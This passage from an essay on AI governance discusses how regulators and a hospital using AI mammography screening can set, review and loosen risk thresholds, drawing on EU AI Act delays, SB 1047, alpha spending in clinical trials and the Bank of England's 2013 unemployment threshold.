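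The EU did the opposite with its rules for high-risk systems. Many of these rules, including those for AI used in hiring and credit, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment postponing them to December 2027 came into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. Companies had some warning, because the Commission had proposed a delay the previous November. But those that had spent money to comply on time had reason to regret it, and they may wait longer before preparing for the next deadline.

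Loosening a trigger should also require more evidence than tightening it. If a trigger that is too lax does nine times as much harm as one that is too strict, the hospital should tighten it whenever the chance that it is too lax is above 10%, and loosen it only when at least 90% sure that the looser value is safe.

If reviews can tighten a limit but never loosen it, the limit can become too strict. Suppose each review's estimate is typically off by about 10%, in either direction, and a hospital accepts every stricter estimate and no looser ones. By chance alone, its limit will be about 12% too strict after five reviews and about 20% too strict after 25. Reviews therefore need some way to loosen a limit, for instance when two in a row support it, and each review should use all the evidence so far, not only the latest estimate.

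Somebody outside the organisation should approve any loosening of a threshold. California's *SB 1047*, a 2024 AI safety bill that the governor vetoed, would have created a Board of Frontier Models to approve yearly changes to the definition of a covered model. Tightening shouldn't need approval, because waiting for it could use up the lead time.

The hospital should also publish its reasons for each change and the evidence that would have led it to decide otherwise. A board that loosens its trigger because recruitment has sped up would then find it awkward to loosen it again two years later because recruitment has slowed and the trigger is hard to meet.

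Finally, missing a review should have consequences. At present, the old number stays in force if the Commission never reviews its threshold. Instead, permission to expand the AI could expire if the deployer doesn't submit its evidence on time. Permission to keep using the AI should last longer, since switching off a good screening system over late paperwork could harm patients. If the deployer submits everything and the regulator is late, the existing limits should continue, so that the deployer isn't penalized for the regulator's lack of staff.

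### Alpha spending in clinical trials

Even with all these rules, a manager could keep asking for a looser limit until somebody agreed. Suppose that a bad proposal has a 5% chance of getting past each review, independently of the others. With quarterly reviews, the chance that it gets through at least once in five years is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Researchers running clinical trials have the same problem. They want to check the results early, in case a drug works so well that it would be wrong to keep giving other patients a placebo. But if they check a useless drug's results five times during a trial, testing at the usual 5% level each time, the chance that it will look effective at least once is about 14%.

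Gordon Lan and David DeMets published a solution in 1983, in *Discrete Sequential Boundaries for Clinical Trials*. Before the trial, researchers fix the total chance of a false positive, called alpha, and choose a function that determines how much of it they may have used by any stage. They don't have to fix the number or the dates of the checks. If *a*(*s*) is the amount available once they have a fraction *s* of the planned data, then a check at *s*₂ that follows one at *s*₁ may add at most

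*a*(*s*₂) − *a*(*s*₁)

to the risk of a false positive. An extra check therefore divides the allowance into smaller pieces without increasing it. The table shows two common functions for a total of 5%.

| Share of the data collected | Cautious early on: *a*(*s*) = 2 − 2Φ(1.96/√*s*) | More even: *a*(*s*) = 0.05 × ln(1 + (*e* − 1)*s*) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.01% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 0.6% | 3.1% |
| 75% | 2.4% | 4.1% |
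| 100% | 5% | 5% |

(Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.)

With the cautious function, researchers can stop a trial early only if the results are overwhelming. They often need less evidence to stop because a drug seems harmful than because it seems to work. This is similar to a threshold that is easier to tighten than to loosen.

The hospital could cap at 5% its total risk over five years of wrongly loosening the limit on how far its radiologists' unaided performance may fall. If it spread that risk evenly over time, a review after one year could use 1%, and an extra review three months later only another 0.25%. A manager who asked for four reviews a year instead of one would not increase the total risk. The hospital could still hold a review whenever an incident required it.

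But researchers using this method shouldn't schedule an extra check because the results are starting to look good, and managers will be tempted to. The calculation also requires a measurement with a known margin of error, such as the share of cancers that radiologists find in old scans. Nobody can calculate a comparable chance of error for the judgement that a model wouldn't "significantly help" a terrorist.

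A more basic difference is that a drug stays the same during a trial, whereas a supplier may update an AI system every few months. Evidence about the old version may not apply to the new one. Alpha spending can stop people from asking repeatedly until they get a favourable result by chance, but it doesn't account for changes in the facts. The hospital would need a new allowance after a major update, and someone outside the hospital should decide whether an update counts as major, because the managers would benefit from a new allowance.

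### The Bank of England's 7% threshold

On 7 August 2013 the Bank of England announced that it would not consider raising interest rates from 0.5% until unemployment had fallen to 7%. Unemployment was then 7.8%, and the Bank expected the fall to take about three years. It listed three exceptions in advance, covering forecast inflation, the public's expectations of inflation, and threats to financial stability. It also stressed that it would reconsider rates at 7%, not automatically raise them.

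By January 2014, less than six months later, the official unemployment rate was 7.1%. In February the Bank replaced the threshold with a promise to use up the economy's spare capacity before raising rates, and to raise them only gradually. It would judge spare capacity from many indicators. Unemployment fell below 7% soon afterwards, but the Bank didn't raise rates until November 2017, when unemployment was 4.3%.

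Companies hired many more people than the Bank expected for the amount they produced, so the economy had recovered less than the fall in unemployment suggested. A quarterly review of the threshold alone might have lowered it from 7% to 6.5%, which would also have been too high. The Bank had to reconsider whether unemployment was the right indicator.

This case counts against a complete ban on loosening while a trigger is close. Inflation fell to about zero in 2015, partly because oil became cheaper, so a rule that forced the Bank to raise rates when unemployment reached 7% would probably have done harm. The Bank could avoid this because its threshold required only a review. But its promise became much harder for outsiders to check when it was tied to spare capacity instead of unemployment.

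The mammography hospital has more to lose by waiting than a central bank does. A bank that raises rates too late can usually raise them faster afterwards, but the hospital may have no readers left. If its board concludes near the trigger that it has been using the wrong indicator, the hospital could still take the required action and ask an outside panel to decide quickly whether to continue. At eleven readers, the required action is to start recruiting, which the hospital can stop if the panel finds no reason to worry.

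### Lobbying and neglect

A critic could say that any reviewable threshold invites lobbying. The French and German governments' wish to ease the burden on their own companies is a clear example. If there were five reviews a year, a company that would save millions from a looser limit could send lawyers to all five, while patients and small charities couldn't.

But an interested party can be right to want a change. Bengio and other experts also wanted to revise the European threshold, and a regulator that rejected every change a company liked would leave some of its own mistakes uncorrected. The critic has a stronger case when a company needs to succeed only once, as it would if it wanted to publish a model's weights.

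The opposite danger is that people will ignore a threshold they can't revise. If the forecasts are roughly right, a unit with 36 staff will soon have more than a hundred models above 10²⁵ to oversee. It would have to choose which ones to examine, and those choices would matter more than the legal number. Officials can also relax a number case by case without amending it. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a provider may argue that its model isn't dangerous despite exceeding the threshold, but it bears the burden of proof. This exception is sensible, but if the Commission accepted dozens of these arguments, it would in effect raise the threshold without the scrutiny an amendment receives.

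For most thresholds, neglect seems a greater danger than lobbying. Lobbying at a public review leaves a record, and a later review can tighten a limit that was loosened too far, but when everyone quietly ignores a threshold, there may be no record of it. For irreversible steps such as publishing model weights, officials should loosen thresholds only after a long notice period, even if that leaves the limit too strict for a while.
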